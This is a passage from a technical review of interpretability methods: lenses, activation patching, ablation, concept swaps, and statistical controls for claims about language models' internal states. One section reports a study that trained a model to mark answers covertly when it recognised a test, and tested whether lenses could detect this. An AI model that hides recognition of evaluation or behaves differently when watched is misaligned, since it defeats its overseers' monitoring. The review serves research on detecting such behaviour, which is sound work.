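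This result doesn't show that the logit lens was wrong and the mixture model right. A state can lie in the Turkish cloud because it preserves the question's script or word endings, even if its meaning is stored in a form that fits English words best. English also appeared in some of the mixture model's results. In Aya-23, for example, it became the most likely language on many more prompts for a stretch of layers, then receded. Bayazit and colleagues point out that there is no known right answer to check any of the methods against. All their models had 7 to 9 billion parameters, so larger models may differ.

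A third study, *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (Harrasse, Draye and colleagues, 2026), looked at individual features. The researchers trained small GPT-2-style models on English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese text, of which 20% to 90% was English. They then trained cross-layer transcoders, which imitate a model's MLPs using sparse features that can each write to several later layers. They scored each feature by how evenly it was active across the five languages, from 0 for a feature active in only one language to 1 for a feature equally active in all five.

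Scores were low in the early layers, rose in the middle and fell again towards the end, whatever the share of English in the training data. The same happened in a model trained on equal parts of French, German, Arabic and Chinese, with no English. A model can therefore develop a shared space in its middle layers without English, though English can still influence that space. As the share of English in training grew, the overlap between other languages' features and English features rose from 77% to 84%.

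Together, these studies make it plausible that concepts in Llama-2 and similar models are biased towards English. The measured strength of this bias depends on the method, and none of the measurements shows that the middle layers contain English words. The feature study is also limited because its main models had at most 178 million parameters, although a 1-billion-parameter Llama model showed the same rise and fall.

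### Does the computation depend on English?

Schut and colleagues offer the strongest evidence that a model thinks in English. They made steering vectors by subtracting hidden states on one set of sentences from those on another, such as sentences about love and about hate. They added such a vector to a model's hidden states as it wrote, together with another vector that encouraged the desired output language. Steering counted as successful if the model used the target word and remained coherent. Across 72 target words, vectors made from English sentences generally worked better than vectors made from sentences in the output language. For example, English sentences were more effective than French ones for making a model write about animals in French.

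Schut and colleagues argue that if the concept space were neutral, vectors from every language should work about equally well, but that follows only if the vectors are equally accurate. Models handle English best, and words in other languages more often break into several tokens, so English sentences may give a more accurate estimate of the same neutral concept. Removing the English component from the English vectors would help test this. If they still worked best, their advantage would come from accuracy rather than from being English.

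In the Claude experiment, Gurnee and colleagues also replaced the lens directions for "big" and "bigger" with those for "long" and "longer", and the model's answer changed from 大 ("big") to 长 ("long"). This shows that the answer depends on what those directions contain, but not that it depends on their English part. Each direction may combine a concept, such as bigness or length, with a part specific to English. The swap would then change the concept and leave the English part in place. Because 大 and 长 express the same concepts, the answer should change even if the model doesn't use the English part.

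Swapping the Chinese words directly gives a useful comparison, and Nanda and his collaborators used it as a baseline on Qwen 3.6 27B. They counted both the readings and the interventions as successful replications. On balance, Nanda thinks the model probably represents things in English by default, though he suspects that Chinese models use a mixture. But they fitted their lens on 25 prompts, mostly from the Pile, a largely English collection of text, so its directions are probably less accurate for Chinese words, which puts the Chinese baseline at a disadvantage.

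Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *Separating Tongue from Thought*, tested whether a concept can be separated from its language at all. They ran Llama-2 7B on two translation prompts, one asking for the German word for "book" in Italian and the other for the French word for "lemon" in Chinese. They copied the hidden state at the last token of the first prompt into the same layer of the second, with these results:

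| Layer of the copied state | Answer to the second prompt |
|---|---|
| 0–11 | "Lemon" in Chinese |
| 12–16 | "Lemon" in Italian |
| 17–31 | "Book" in Italian |

Copying the state in the middle range of layers changed the output's language but not its concept. The model had apparently determined the output language at this position before it added the concept, which doesn't fit a process that finds the English word first and chooses a language later.

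They then took the hidden states for one concept from prompts in German, Dutch, Chinese, Spanish and Russian, averaged them, and put the average into a French-to-Chinese translation prompt. The model translated the concept better with this average than with the states from a single prompt. If each language stored the concept in its own way, the average should have been a useless mixture. Averaging over different prompts in the same pair of languages brought no such gain, so the improvement came from combining languages. They saw the same improvement in other models, including Llama 2 70B and Aya 23 8B.

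Dumas and colleagues conclude that models represent concepts independently of language. Their result rules out a separate translation process for every pair of languages, but it doesn't fully rule out English as the common format. If the model converted the German, Dutch and Russian words for "lemon" into something like the English word, averaging their representations would also work well, even though none of the prompts contained English.

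Separate features in the late layers seem to control the output language. Harrasse and colleagues switched off these features for one language and switched on those for another, which made the correct word in the new language rank much higher. Getting it to first place usually took further changes. An English word in the middle layers might therefore represent a concept that the late features have not yet put into a language.

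A more direct test of dependence would be to compute the average difference between middle-layer states for English words and for their translations, then remove that difference while the model translates from French to Chinese. Removing an equally large German component would be a control. If removing the English component made translation much worse than removing the German one, the model would be relying on something specific to English. If "flower" disappeared from the middle-layer readings but the model still answered 花, the English token would be a by-product of how the model stores the concept.

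## Testing by intervention whether the model uses the decoded content

An intervention changes the hidden state while the model runs and measures the effect on the output. For example, an experimenter can remove the English component from a state and check whether the translation gets worse. Inferring a mechanism from a decoded token requires four premises, and only an intervention can test the last one, that the model uses the decoded content.

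A reading can't show whether the model uses the decoded content. Suppose two models are identical up to layer 20 and share an unembedding matrix. After layer 20, the first model looks up the capital of whatever country the state represents, while the second ignores the country and copies an answer from earlier in the text. The logit lens gives the same readings at layer 20 for both models. Even if it correctly shows "France" on every prompt, only the first model uses "France". A Jacobian lens does take the later layers into account, but it averages their effect over other prompts, so it can't show whether the model used the content on a particular prompt.

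### Patching, ablation and steering

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, explain activation patching with two prompts, "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in":

1. Run the model on the Eiffel Tower prompt and save one of its internal vectors, such as the hidden state at one layer and token.
2. Run the model on the Colosseum prompt, but put the saved vector in the same place.
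3. Compare the answer with the usual one, "Rome".

If the model now answers "Paris", the saved vector carried something that distinguishes the two prompts and affects the answer. But a whole hidden state contains many things, so this doesn't show that the decoded token was responsible. Gupta and colleagues' patches between tasks had the same limit, since they showed only which set of answers a state carried.

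The result also depends on how many positions are patched. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) prove in *Whose Effect Is It?* that patching every position of a layer has exactly the same effect as replacing the whole prompt, provided the two prompts have the same length. Such a patch always succeeds, so its success doesn't show which content the model uses. A narrow patch can understate an effect. In one of their examples, two film reviews differed in an adjective and a verb. Patching either word alone at layer 2 of Qwen2.5-0.5B moved the answer only about half as far as patching the whole layer, because the unpatched word still influenced the answer.

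Ablation and steering change a state along a single direction v, here a vector of length 1:

| Intervention | New state | If the answer changes as predicted | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patching | The state, or part of it, from another prompt | Something that differs between the prompts passes through here and affects the answer | The difference may reach the answer through another position |
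| Ablation | h − (v · h)v | The model needed something along v, unless the change did general damage | The model may not need v, or may have a second copy of the content |
| Steering | h + αv | Later layers can respond to v | The direction, strength or layer may be wrong |

A null result from ablation applies only to the task tested. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports an experiment whose prompt described a trip with croissants, the Louvre and a famous iron tower. The researchers removed the Jacobian-lens vector for "France" from the layers between 38% and 54% of the way through Claude. The model still named the country almost as well as before. But when asked for a country that the sentence did *not* describe, it wrongly said "France" about five times as often as before. Someone who had tested only the first question would have concluded that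 the model did not use the "France" representation in those layers.

Steering shows what a direction can do, which may differ from what it does in an ordinary run. Researchers told Claude that someone might have implanted a thought in its activations, and added the vector for "lightning" throughout the user's message. Claude named lightning only at the point in its reply where it reported the thought, so the vector did more than make Claude say the word at the first opportunity. But the result doesn't show that the "lightning" direction plays any role when nobody adds it.

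### Swapping one concept for another

Gurnee and colleagues' main intervention exchanges two concepts and leaves the rest of the state alone. Each token has a lens vector at each layer, which is its row of W_U J_ℓ. For a source token s and a target token t, put their vectors side by side in a matrix V = [v_s v_t]. The swap is then

c = V⁺h

h_new = h + V(σ(c) − c)

Here V⁺ is the pseudoinverse of V, c holds the two coordinates of the state along v_s and v_t, and σ exchanges them.

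Suppose that v_s is (1, 0, 0), v_t is (0.6, 0.8, 0) and the state is (5.6, 0.8, 3). This state is 5v_s + 1v_t plus a component of 3 perpendicular to both vectors, so c is (5, 1). Swapping the coordinates gives 1v_s + 5v_t plus the same component, which is (4, 4, 3). The pseudoinverse corrects for the overlap between the two vectors, whereas dot products would have given coordinates of 5.6 and 4.

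The researchers usually made the swap at every token position and in a band of layers, as *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* also does. A successful swap therefore doesn't show at which position the model used the concept, even if the lens displayed it at only one.

In the verbal-report experiment, the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of an item from a category and then name it. When it thought of a sport, the lens showed "Soccer" just before the answer, and the model answered "Soccer". When the researchers swapped the vector for "Soccer" with the one for "Rugby", it answered "Rugby". They repeated this in fourteen categories, always choosing a target outside the model's ten most likely answers. The swap brought the target into the top five on 88% of trials.

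Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that some success was to be expected, because they had built the lens from effects on output tokens. To test whether the lens directions matter more than other directions that represent the same concept, they obtained a second vector for each concept without using the lens. For example, they recorded the model's state after "Tell me about rugby" and subtracted the average for 100 other concepts. They then split this concept vector into an inside part, which was the best approximation they could build from 16 lens vectors with non-negative weights, and the remainder.

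The inside part held a median of 6% to 7% of the concept vector's variance, but swapping along the inside parts brought the target into the top five on 59% of trials, compared with 5% when swapping along the remainders.

These figures compare changes of equal size. In a concept vector of length 1, the part inside the lens space, with 6.5% of the variance, has a length of about 0.25, and the remainder has a length of about 0.97. Rescaling them to the same length strengthens the inside part almost fourfold relative to the remainder. The experiment therefore shows that a change inside the lens space has a far greater effect than an equally large change outside it, but not how much each part contributes at its natural size.

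The remaining 5% could have been indirect, if later layers detected the concept in the remainder and wrote it back into the lens directions. To test this, Gurnee and colleagues recorded the relevant lens coordinates in a normal run, then clamped them to those values at every position and layer while swapping the remainder. The success rate fell to zero.

The clamping result in this experiment may be weaker evidence than it seems. Near the end of the network, the lens vector for "Rugby" is almost the same as the row of the unembedding matrix that gives "Rugby" its score, so holding that coordinate fixed in the last layers could block the answer however the model computed it. Questions with an unspoken intermediate step avoid this problem because the clamp applies to the intermediate concept and leaves the answer free to change.

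For 90 such questions, the researchers built a vector for each intermediate by averaging over prompts that implied it in different ways. This time, the inside part accounted for roughly 10% to 15% of the variance.

| What they swapped | New answer in first place |
|---|---|
| The lens vectors themselves | 60% |
| Inside part of the concept vector | 61% |
| Remainder | 28% |
| Remainder, with the intermediate's lens coordinates clamped | 6% |

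The remainder does have an effect here, but most of that effect disappears when the intermediate can't return to the lens directions. This drop is the better evidence that Claude reasons with content in those directions.

A swap can also change some of a model's outputs but not others. When Claude read a Spanish passage and the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French", it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez as a famous author in the passage's language, and the franc instead of the peseta as the old currency. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, the neuroscientists Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues interpret this as a split between flexible and routine processing. However, the swap covered only the question's tokens, so the states at the passage's tokens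 still contained everything about its language. The result shows that continuing the text doesn't depend on "Spanish" as decoded at the question, but it could still depend on similar content elsewhere.

### The country that makes champagne

In *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, Nanda considers the prompt "The capital city of the country that makes champagne is". The natural account is that the model gets from champagne to France, then from France to Paris. If swapping "France" for "Italy" changes the answer to "Rome", that seems to confirm this account.

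There is a rival explanation. "France" and "Paris" may share a direction for anything French, with one adding "country" to it and the other "capital city". The model could then infer Frenchness from "champagne" and the need for a capital from "capital city", and add the two. France would never be a step on the way to Paris. Write the four lens vectors as

France = French + country

Italy = Italian + country

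Paris = French + capital

Rome = Italian + capital

Subtracting gives

Italy − France = Italian − French = Rome − Paris

Replacing France with Italy then changes the state in exactly the same direction as replacing Paris with Rome. Swapping the countries produces "Rome" only because it also swaps the capitals. A simpler alternative explanation is that the vectors for "France" and "Paris" merely overlap, so swapping the countries has a weaker version of the effect of swapping the capitals.

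Comparing the two swaps layer by layer separates these accounts. Suppose the model has identified France 40% of the way through its layers and retrieves Paris at around 60%. Between those depths, swapping the country should give "Rome". Swapping the capitals should do little, because the state doesn't yet contain "Paris" and later layers will still retrieve it from "France". After 60%, only the capital swap should work. If the two pairs share a direction, both swaps should work about equally well at the same depths. If "France" only overlaps with "Paris", swapping the capitals should always work better.

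Gurnee and colleagues tested intermediate swaps on 50 two-step questions. When they swapped the intermediate for a random one from the same category, the model's top answer matched the new intermediate on 54% of trials for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% for Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. They then compared swaps at different depths in Sonnet and found that swapping the intermediate took effect a median of about 17% earlier than swapping the answer. Nanda adds that the intermediate swap was also significantly more effective in the middle layers, which neither rival explanation predicts.

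The comparison of depths used only trials in which the swap had worked, and it reported a median, so a rival explanation may still be right for some questions. The comparison supports the view that Claude used a separate intermediate step in many of those trials, but it does not establish this for any particular question, such as the one about champagne.

In another experiment, the prompt contained a history of choices between A and B that ended in A, a statement that the last outcome had made Claude happy or sad, and a request for its next choice. The lens showed "repeat" after a happy outcome and "switch" after a sad one, although the prompt mentioned both strategies. Swapping the directions for these two words changed Claude's answer from A to B and from B to A. This result is harder to explain by a shared direction, because "switch" corresponds to B only when the previous choice is A.

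### The replication on Qwen

Nanda and two collaborators repeated the comparison on Qwen 3.6 27B, with new questions suited to that model. They measured how much each swap raised the probability of the new right answer. At first, swapping the intermediate seemed to work, though weakly, but Nanda reports that on closer examination swapping the answer "turned out to strictly dominate". On some of the prompts he looked at, the two swaps worked about equally well, as we would expect if France and Paris share a direction.

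Nanda's explanation is that their questions were too easy and contained many linearly related pairs, such as France and Paris. This is plausible, but he proposed it after seeing the result, and only a test on harder questions could confirm it. Until then, the Qwen experiment is no evidence that Qwen uses a separate intermediate step. It doesn't overturn the result on Claude, since a weaker model may answer in one step what a stronger one answers in two. The verbal-report experiment did replicate, with a weak positive effect.

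### Unnatural states and inaccurate directions

An intervention can produce a state that the model would never reach by itself. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives a geometric example. Suppose all natural states lie within a circle of radius 5 around zero, and both (5, 0) and (0, 5) are natural. Combining the first number of (5, 0) with the second number of (0, 5) gives (5, 5), which is about 7.1 from the centre and so outside the circle, even though each of its numbers occurs in a natural state.

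They found such divergence from natural states with three common methods, including patches along a simple average difference and states rebuilt by a sparse autoencoder. Whether the divergence is harmful depends on the claim being tested. It does no harm to a claim about behaviour if later layers ignore the unnatural part, but it is harmful if it activates a pathway that ordinary inputs leave unused or changes behaviour that the experiment doesn't measure. In a 7-billion-parameter model, they reduced the divergence without losing accuracy by adding a penalty for unnatural states when training the intervention.

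This objection applies to lens swaps, because putting Italy into an internal state that otherwise describes champagne may create a combination that no normal text produces. Gurnee and colleagues sometimes doubled the strength of the swap. In the numerical example above, that would change the coordinates from (5, 1) to (−3, 9), and a coordinate of −3 might never occur naturally.

This objection is weaker when the intervention produces a specific, predicted answer. Random disruption might remove "Paris" as the top prediction, but it would rarely put "Rome" there, so a successful swap still shows that later layers can get from Italy to Rome. It is less certain that they normally get from France to Paris in the same way. A drop in accuracy after ablation is much weaker evidence, because almost any damage could cause one.

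Errors in the direction itself cause a different problem. The lens vector comes from an average over other texts, and Yan and colleagues analyse it as a local linear approximation that is biased over larger distances. Suppose a state contains a concept with strength 1, and the lens vector is 60 degrees off the concept's true direction. Ablating along the lens vector removes only a quarter of the concept, because the squared cosine of 60 degrees is 0.25. Subtracting twice the lens vector would remove the whole concept, but it would also add an unrelated component with a strength of 1.73, which is larger than the concept was. Nanda expects errors of this kind to matter more for interventions than for readings.

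This most weakens the evidence from failed swaps and ablations. Gurnee and colleagues replaced "France" with "China" in prompts about France's capital, language and continent, and did the same with months, animals and numbers. The new answer ranked first in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when the swap was made at double strength. It ranked first in 42 of 48 trials for countries but in none for numbers. Swaps failed most often where the original concept was already weak in the lens. Claude may handle small numbers without the lens directions, or the lens may have the wrong directions for them, and the failed swaps can't show which.

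### Compensation by later layers

Later layers can also hide the effect of an intervention. Makelov and colleagues cite earlier work in which normally inactive components took over when researchers disabled another one. If a component adds 3 points to the score of "Paris", and a backup adds 2 points once that component is ablated, the score falls by only 1 point, a third of what the component contributed.

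If ablation has no effect on the output, the model may still use the decoded content, because later components can compensate for its removal. One can narrow the question by repeating the ablation with those components held at their values from the normal run, which prevents them from compensating. Compensation is a weaker objection when a swap changes the output from "Paris" to "Rome", because it would tend to restore "Paris" and gives no reason for "Rome" to appear.

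### Dormant paths

The most disputed objection concerns patches that change only part of a vector. Makelov and colleagues illustrate it with a tiny network that copies its input. The network turns an input x into three hidden numbers, (x, 0, x), and outputs the third plus twice the second. Only the third number carries x to the output. The first also equals x, but the output doesn't depend on it. They call the second dormant because it could affect the output but is always 0.

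Patching from input 5 into input 1 along the direction (1, 1, 0), an equal mixture of the first two numbers, changes the state from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1) and the output from 1 to 5. This direction therefore seems to carry the input, but the third number, which really carries it, hasn't changed. The patch took the difference between the inputs from the first number and used it to change the second.

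They found a similar case in GPT-2 Small. In a typical prompt, Mary and John go to a shop, and the text breaks off after "John gave a bottle of milk to". The correct next word is "Mary", which the model predicts using the order of the two names. The researchers used distributed alignment search (DAS) to train a direction so that patching along it would make the model treat the names as if they were in the opposite order and prefer "John". In one MLP, patching this direction reduced the lead of "Mary" by 46.7%. After they removed the part of the direction that couldn't affect the MLP's output, the reduction was only 13.5%. Patching the entire MLP increased the lead by 8%. They could find a direction with an even stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random ones.

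Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that the test would reject a correct answer. Everyone agrees that the third number in the tiny network is the right direction. Yet removing the part of that direction with no effect on the output leaves only 20% of the patch's effect, so the output changes from 1 to 1.8 instead of to 5.

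Wu and colleagues also distrust the 46.7%. By this measure, a patch that lowers the probability of "Mary" from 50.5% to 50.25% halves her lead, even though the answer stays the same. Only 4.2% of answers changed in the experiment itself, which they count as a failure to find anything. They add that a second experiment, on factual recall, trained each direction on a single pair of facts, so the directions probably wouldn't generalise. That criticism doesn't apply to the experiment with names, which Makelov and colleagues tested on new names and sentence patterns. Wu and colleagues call the work extremely valuable, but they think the supposed illusions reflect how networks represent information.

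The reply shows that removing the ineffective part is not a reliable test by itself, but it doesn't explain away the contrast between one direction in the MLP and the whole MLP. Tanyel and Ayvaz later described this contrast in general terms. They proved that when one splits a state into perpendicular parts, the effects of patching each part add up to approximately the effect of patching the whole. So a part can have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest has an opposite effect. On film reviews in Qwen2.5-0.5B, patching a DAS direction just before the output changed the answer three times as much as patching the whole state. Training DAS to match the whole prompt's effect, instead of rewarding larger effects, removed most of the excess across their experiments. A larger effect is therefore not evidence that a direction captures the concept better.

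This comparison also misses some cases. In the tiny network, patching the misleading direction changes the output from 1 to 5, exactly as patching the whole state does.

The danger is smaller for lens swaps, because nobody trains a lens vector to change the answer to the question under test. It still exists because the Jacobian selects directions by their effect on later states, whether or not ordinary states vary along them, so a lens vector could include a dormant part. Makelov and colleagues argue that patches to the hidden state are less vulnerable than patches inside an MLP, because the hidden state at a position contains everything that earlier layers have added there, and none of it can bypass the patch. After layer 8 of GPT-2 Small, they found no direction in the hidden state that all later components ignored. In their experiment with names, a direction trained on that state passed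 the test that the MLP direction had failed. Its effect was 140.7%, and still 127.5% after they removed the part that the relevant attention heads couldn't read.

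## A worked set of controls for one mechanistic claim

Suppose a researcher claims that "by layer 18 of 32 the model has decided that this review is positive" because "positive" is the top token in the logit lens at layer 18, at the end of the prompt. Several things other than a decision could produce this result, and each needs its own test. The model, the reviews and their numbers are imaginary, but the studies cited are real.

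The researcher has 1,000 film reviews, half positive and half negative, and 20 differently worded templates for prompting the model to give a review's sentiment. The researcher fills each template with its own 50 reviews, 25 of each kind. Every prompt stops just before the answer, as in "The sentiment of this review is". The model answers 94% of these prompts correctly.

### Blank reviews

At layer 18, "positive" ranks first for 80% of the positive reviews, 76% of the negative reviews, and 78% of prompts with blank space in place of the review. Someone who guessed "positive" when it ranked first and "negative" otherwise would be right 52% of the time. The review's content therefore accounts for very little of the 80%. Most of it must come from the template, the last token of the prompt or the lens.

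Real models have defaults like this. *Surrogate Fidelity* (Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues, 2026) applied the logit lens to five models on true-or-false questions about a passage. At layer 0, before any layer had processed the text, the models already leaned substantially towards one of the two answers. The size and direction of the lean depended on the last token, a marker that opens the assistant's turn and is the same for every question. The readings for true and false questions separated almost entirely in the second half of the network.

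A real effect can also leave the top token unchanged. "Positive" might rank first after both good and bad reviews, but lead "negative" by more after the good ones. The researcher therefore measures this lead, the score of "positive" minus the score of "negative". It averages 3.1 for positive reviews, 2.5 for blank ones and 1.9 for negative ones. After the researcher subtracts the lead on the matching blank prompt from each review's lead, the sign of the result matches the sentiment of 72% of the reviews. Blank space is unusual input, so this is worth repeating with neutral text, such as a bus timetable.

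The researcher can still claim that a review's content affects the reading at layer 18.

### Swapped labels

The next control changes the answer labels in the prompt to "A" for positive and "B" for negative, or the reverse. The model's answers follow the labels in both versions. At layer 18, the right letter leads the wrong one in only 51% of prompts, compared with 91% at layer 24. The lead of the word "positive" at layer 18 still matches the sentiment about as often as before.

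So layer 18 contains something favourable or unfavourable, but not yet the answer in the form the task requires. This could be mere association, or the model may decide on the sentiment by layer 18 and pick the letter later. Only a patch can test whether the model has decided by then, so for now the researcher should claim only that the state reflects the review's tone.

### Paraphrased templates

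The 72% is an average over 20 templates, and the results for single templates range from 50% to 92%. A researcher who tried only the best template would have reported a much stronger effect.

*Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) identifies a published claim with this problem. Earlier researchers had studied an attention head in Pythia-160M on a narrow task and labelled it a "previous-token head", meaning that it attends to the token just before the current one. On 150 examples of more varied text, the head attended most to the previous token in only 42% of cases.

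The templates also affect the margin of error. If all 1,000 prompts were independent, the 95% confidence interval around 72% would run from about 69% to 75%. But prompts from the same template tend to succeed or fail together, so each one adds less information. For m prompts per template and a correlation of ρ between them, the variance of the average grows by a factor of

1 + (m − 1)ρ

With 50 prompts per template and a correlation of just 0.05, the factor is 3.45. The 1,000 prompts then provide as much information as about 290 independent ones, and the interval widens to about 67–77%.

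The researcher can get this interval by resampling whole templates. They draw 20 templates at random from the 20, allowing repeats, keep all 50 prompts of each, and calculate the average. After 1,000 such draws, the middle 95% of the averages is the interval. Adding templates would narrow it a lot, but adding reviews to the same 20 templates would narrow it only slightly.

*Sparse Readout Prism* resamples in this way, keeping each case's rewordings and context variants together. Chlenski and colleagues did so for their main results, where they deleted one segment of a prompt at a time and measured the effect. But for one comparison across layers, they resampled 2,105 prompt–segment pairs separately even though the pairs came from only 500 prompts, so those intervals are probably too narrow.

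### Matched lengths

The negative reviews in this collection are longer, and the lead of "positive" falls slightly with length regardless of content. The researcher therefore pairs each positive review with a negative one of the same length in the same template, which leaves 300 pairs. The match with sentiment drops from 72% to 68% (about 62% to 74% when templates are resampled), so length accounted for some of the effect, but most of it remains.

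The reading is correct for only 68% of reviews, so the evidence now supports a claim about reviews on average, not the original claim about "this review".

### Searching many layers and words

These figures assume that the researcher chose layer 18, the last position and the word "positive" in advance. Suppose the researcher had instead looked for any of 50 sentiment words among the top 10 tokens at 32 layers and 20 positions. That makes 32 × 20 × 10 = 6,400 slots. If every slot held a random token from a vocabulary of 100,000, the expected number of hits would be

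6,400 × 50 / 100,000 = 3.2

So about three sentiment words would turn up even if the readings had nothing to do with the review. Some tokens appear in real readings more often than others, so the true number could be much higher or lower. Chance hits also tend to repeat across neighbouring layers, so "delightful" at four layers in a row is less convincing than it looks.

A list of unrelated control words shows how many hits to expect by chance. Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) used one in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*. They trained Qwen3.5-27B to add a § sign to its answer when it recognised a test, without mentioning the test in words. They then tried to predict the sign from earlier hidden states, using the Jacobian lens to read off the total probability of words about evaluation, words about real-world use, and control words. They tested three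 kinds of predictor: the raw totals, the totals minus the control total, and the evaluation total minus the real-world total.

The best version subtracted the real-world words. Its median AUC over four benchmarks was 0.717, where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1. On one of the four, it scored 0.516. The researchers had fixed the range of layers in advance, but they compared 22 versions at 11 positions, so 0.717 is probably slightly too high. They conclude that neither the lens nor the other methods they tested could reliably predict the sign.

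Shuffling the labels gives a more general correction. The researcher randomly reassigns "positive" and "negative" to the reviews within each template, repeats the entire search, and records the best result. After doing this B times, the p-value for the real result is

p = (1 + number of shuffled results at least as good) / (B + 1)

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends this formula for comparing a finding with random alternatives. With B shuffles, the smallest p-value it can give is 1/(B + 1), so 20 shuffles are just enough to get below 0.05. Testing each of the 640 combinations of layer and position separately would require a p-value below 0.05/640, and so about 12,800 shuffles.

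### Untrained networks

Researchers can shuffle the labels to check whether a search could have succeeded by luck, and repeat the search on a network with random weights to check whether the result depends on anything the model has learned. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* trained probes to predict the sentiment of 1,000 sentences from film reviews. The probes did better than guessing at every layer of BERT. But they didn't do significantly better at any layer than the same probes on 100 copies of BERT with random weights, although the gap grew in later layers. For identifying parts of speech, the probes beat those on the random copies only in the middle layers.

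A completely random network is too weak a control for the logit lens. Its unembedding rows are random too, so the row for "positive" has no connection with favourable words. A stricter control keeps the trained token vectors and unembedding matrix and randomises only the layers in between. The same paper used a version of this to study how well Pythia-160M represents the locations of places. The token vectors alone explained about 45% of the variation in latitude and longitude, so much of the apparent map of the world was already in them. Random layers reduced the figure to about 38%, and the trained layers ended up clearly above that.

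Suppose the researcher makes 100 such networks for the review test. Their readings match the sentiment of 57% of reviews on average and 64% at best, against 68% for the real model. The p-value is 1/101, or about 0.01, so the trained layers contribute something. But more than a third of the apparent effect (7 of the 18 points above guessing) appears without them.

### Control tasks

A tuned lens or a probe needs one more check, because it can learn the task itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, studied probes that identify parts of speech in the hidden states of ELMo, an older language model. For the control task, they gave each distinct word a random label from the same 45 parts of speech and kept that label wherever the word appeared. A probe can learn such labels only by memorising them. They call the difference between the two accuracies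 selectivity:

| Probe | Parts of speech | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small neural network | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

We can learn little about ELMo from the neural network's high score, because the network did almost as well on meaningless labels. The control also changed which layer looked better. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but its selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0). A similar control could overturn a claim that some property is clearest at layer 18.

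*Probing via Prompting* (2022) objects that hidden states can still contain the information needed to predict random labels, because the labels depend on the word's identity, which hidden states usually preserve. The paper's own probe scored 74.5% on a control task, even though other tests suggested that the probe itself learned little. Selectivity is therefore more useful for comparing probes of the same kind than as an absolute measure.

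The control should also account for the shortcut that seems most likely. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict which hidden states would lead to a right answer after patching. States from early in the written reasoning succeeded more often, so a probe could do well using position alone. The control therefore shuffled labels only among states at the same position, and all 50 probes in the main analysis did better than this control. The equivalent for the reviews is to shuffle labels only among reviews with the same template and length.

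### A predictor that sees only the text

A simple program that counts favourable and unfavourable words in the reviews gets the sentiment right 84% of the time, compared with 68% for the layer-18 reading. The researcher is using the lens to learn about the model rather than to classify reviews, so the useful cases are those where the model and the word counter disagree, such as "not a dull moment". The length-matched reviews include 90 of these. The layer-18 reading agrees with the model's final answer on 48 of them, about what guessing would give, while the layer-24 reading agrees on 80. The researcher therefore has no evidence that the layer-18 reading reflects anything beyond the tone of individual words.

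Simple features of a prompt can predict a model's behaviour. In the study by Donnelly and colleagues, every prompt from BBH, a set of reasoning problems, began with either "Answer" or "Make". That first word alone predicted the § sign with an AUC of 0.973. One probe scored 0.931 on BBH, but 0.443 to 0.494 on the other three benchmarks.

Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, applied this baseline to methods that describe hidden states in sentences. One of these, Patchscopes, inserts a hidden state into a separate prompt and lets a model continue the text. Another, LIT, trains a model to answer questions about hidden states. The researchers asked for facts such as a country's currency, and compared both methods with a model that saw only the original text and the question:

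| Model | LIT | Patchscopes | Text only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64% | 38% | 64% |
| Ministral 8B | 61% | 27% | 68% |

On average, access to the hidden states brought no advantage. The researchers then trained a model on biographies of invented people, which the describing model had never seen. When the people's traits fitted stereotypes about their names, LIT named the right country for 72% of them. This fell to 3% after the researchers shuffled the traits, because LIT's answers had mostly been based on the names.

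After the shuffle, Patchscopes still correctly identified 24% of favourite sports and 27% of favourite board games. This is probably the search problem again, because Patchscopes had one attempt per layer and any correct attempt counted.

The paper treats the logit lens and the tuned lens as special cases of Patchscopes. Neither lens has a second model that can fill gaps with its own knowledge, so the experiment with invented people applies less to them, but the comparison with the text still applies fully.

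### A second lens

The researcher now fits a tuned lens, which matches the sentiment of 70% of the length-matched reviews at layer 18 and agrees with the logit lens on 80% of them. This agreement is useful only if the two lenses make different kinds of mistakes. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on about 10% of the reviews (0.32 × 0.30), but with 80% agreement, both are wrong on 21%.

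Either the state really does have the wrong tone for those reviews, or the lenses share a flaw. A shared flaw is plausible because both lenses use the model's final normalisation and unembedding matrix. A method that doesn't use that matrix, such as a probe trained on other reviews, would be a more independent check. Testing both lenses on blank reviews would also help. If each independently ranked "positive" first on 78% of them, they would agree 66% of the time (0.78² + 0.22²) with no review text.

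This matters for one of the most thorough attempts to validate a lens. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, used the logit lens to estimate when a model settles on an answer while it is still writing out its reasoning. They counted the model as committed if the lens gave the right answer a probability above 30%. Their alignment score is the share of steps where this matches whether the text has already stated the answer. They report five checks:

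| Check | Result | Limitation |
|---|---|---|
| The last layer's reading matches the model's output | Over 99% | True by definition, whatever the middle layers contain |
| Alignment is higher when the final answer is right | Significant in both models reported | Easy questions could raise both |
| Alignment is high on a logic benchmark with clear steps | 0.914 for Llama 3.1 8B | The other eight models scored 0.495 to 0.807 |
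| Alignment varies between models and benchmarks | 0.044 to 0.916 | Scores from a biased lens can vary too |
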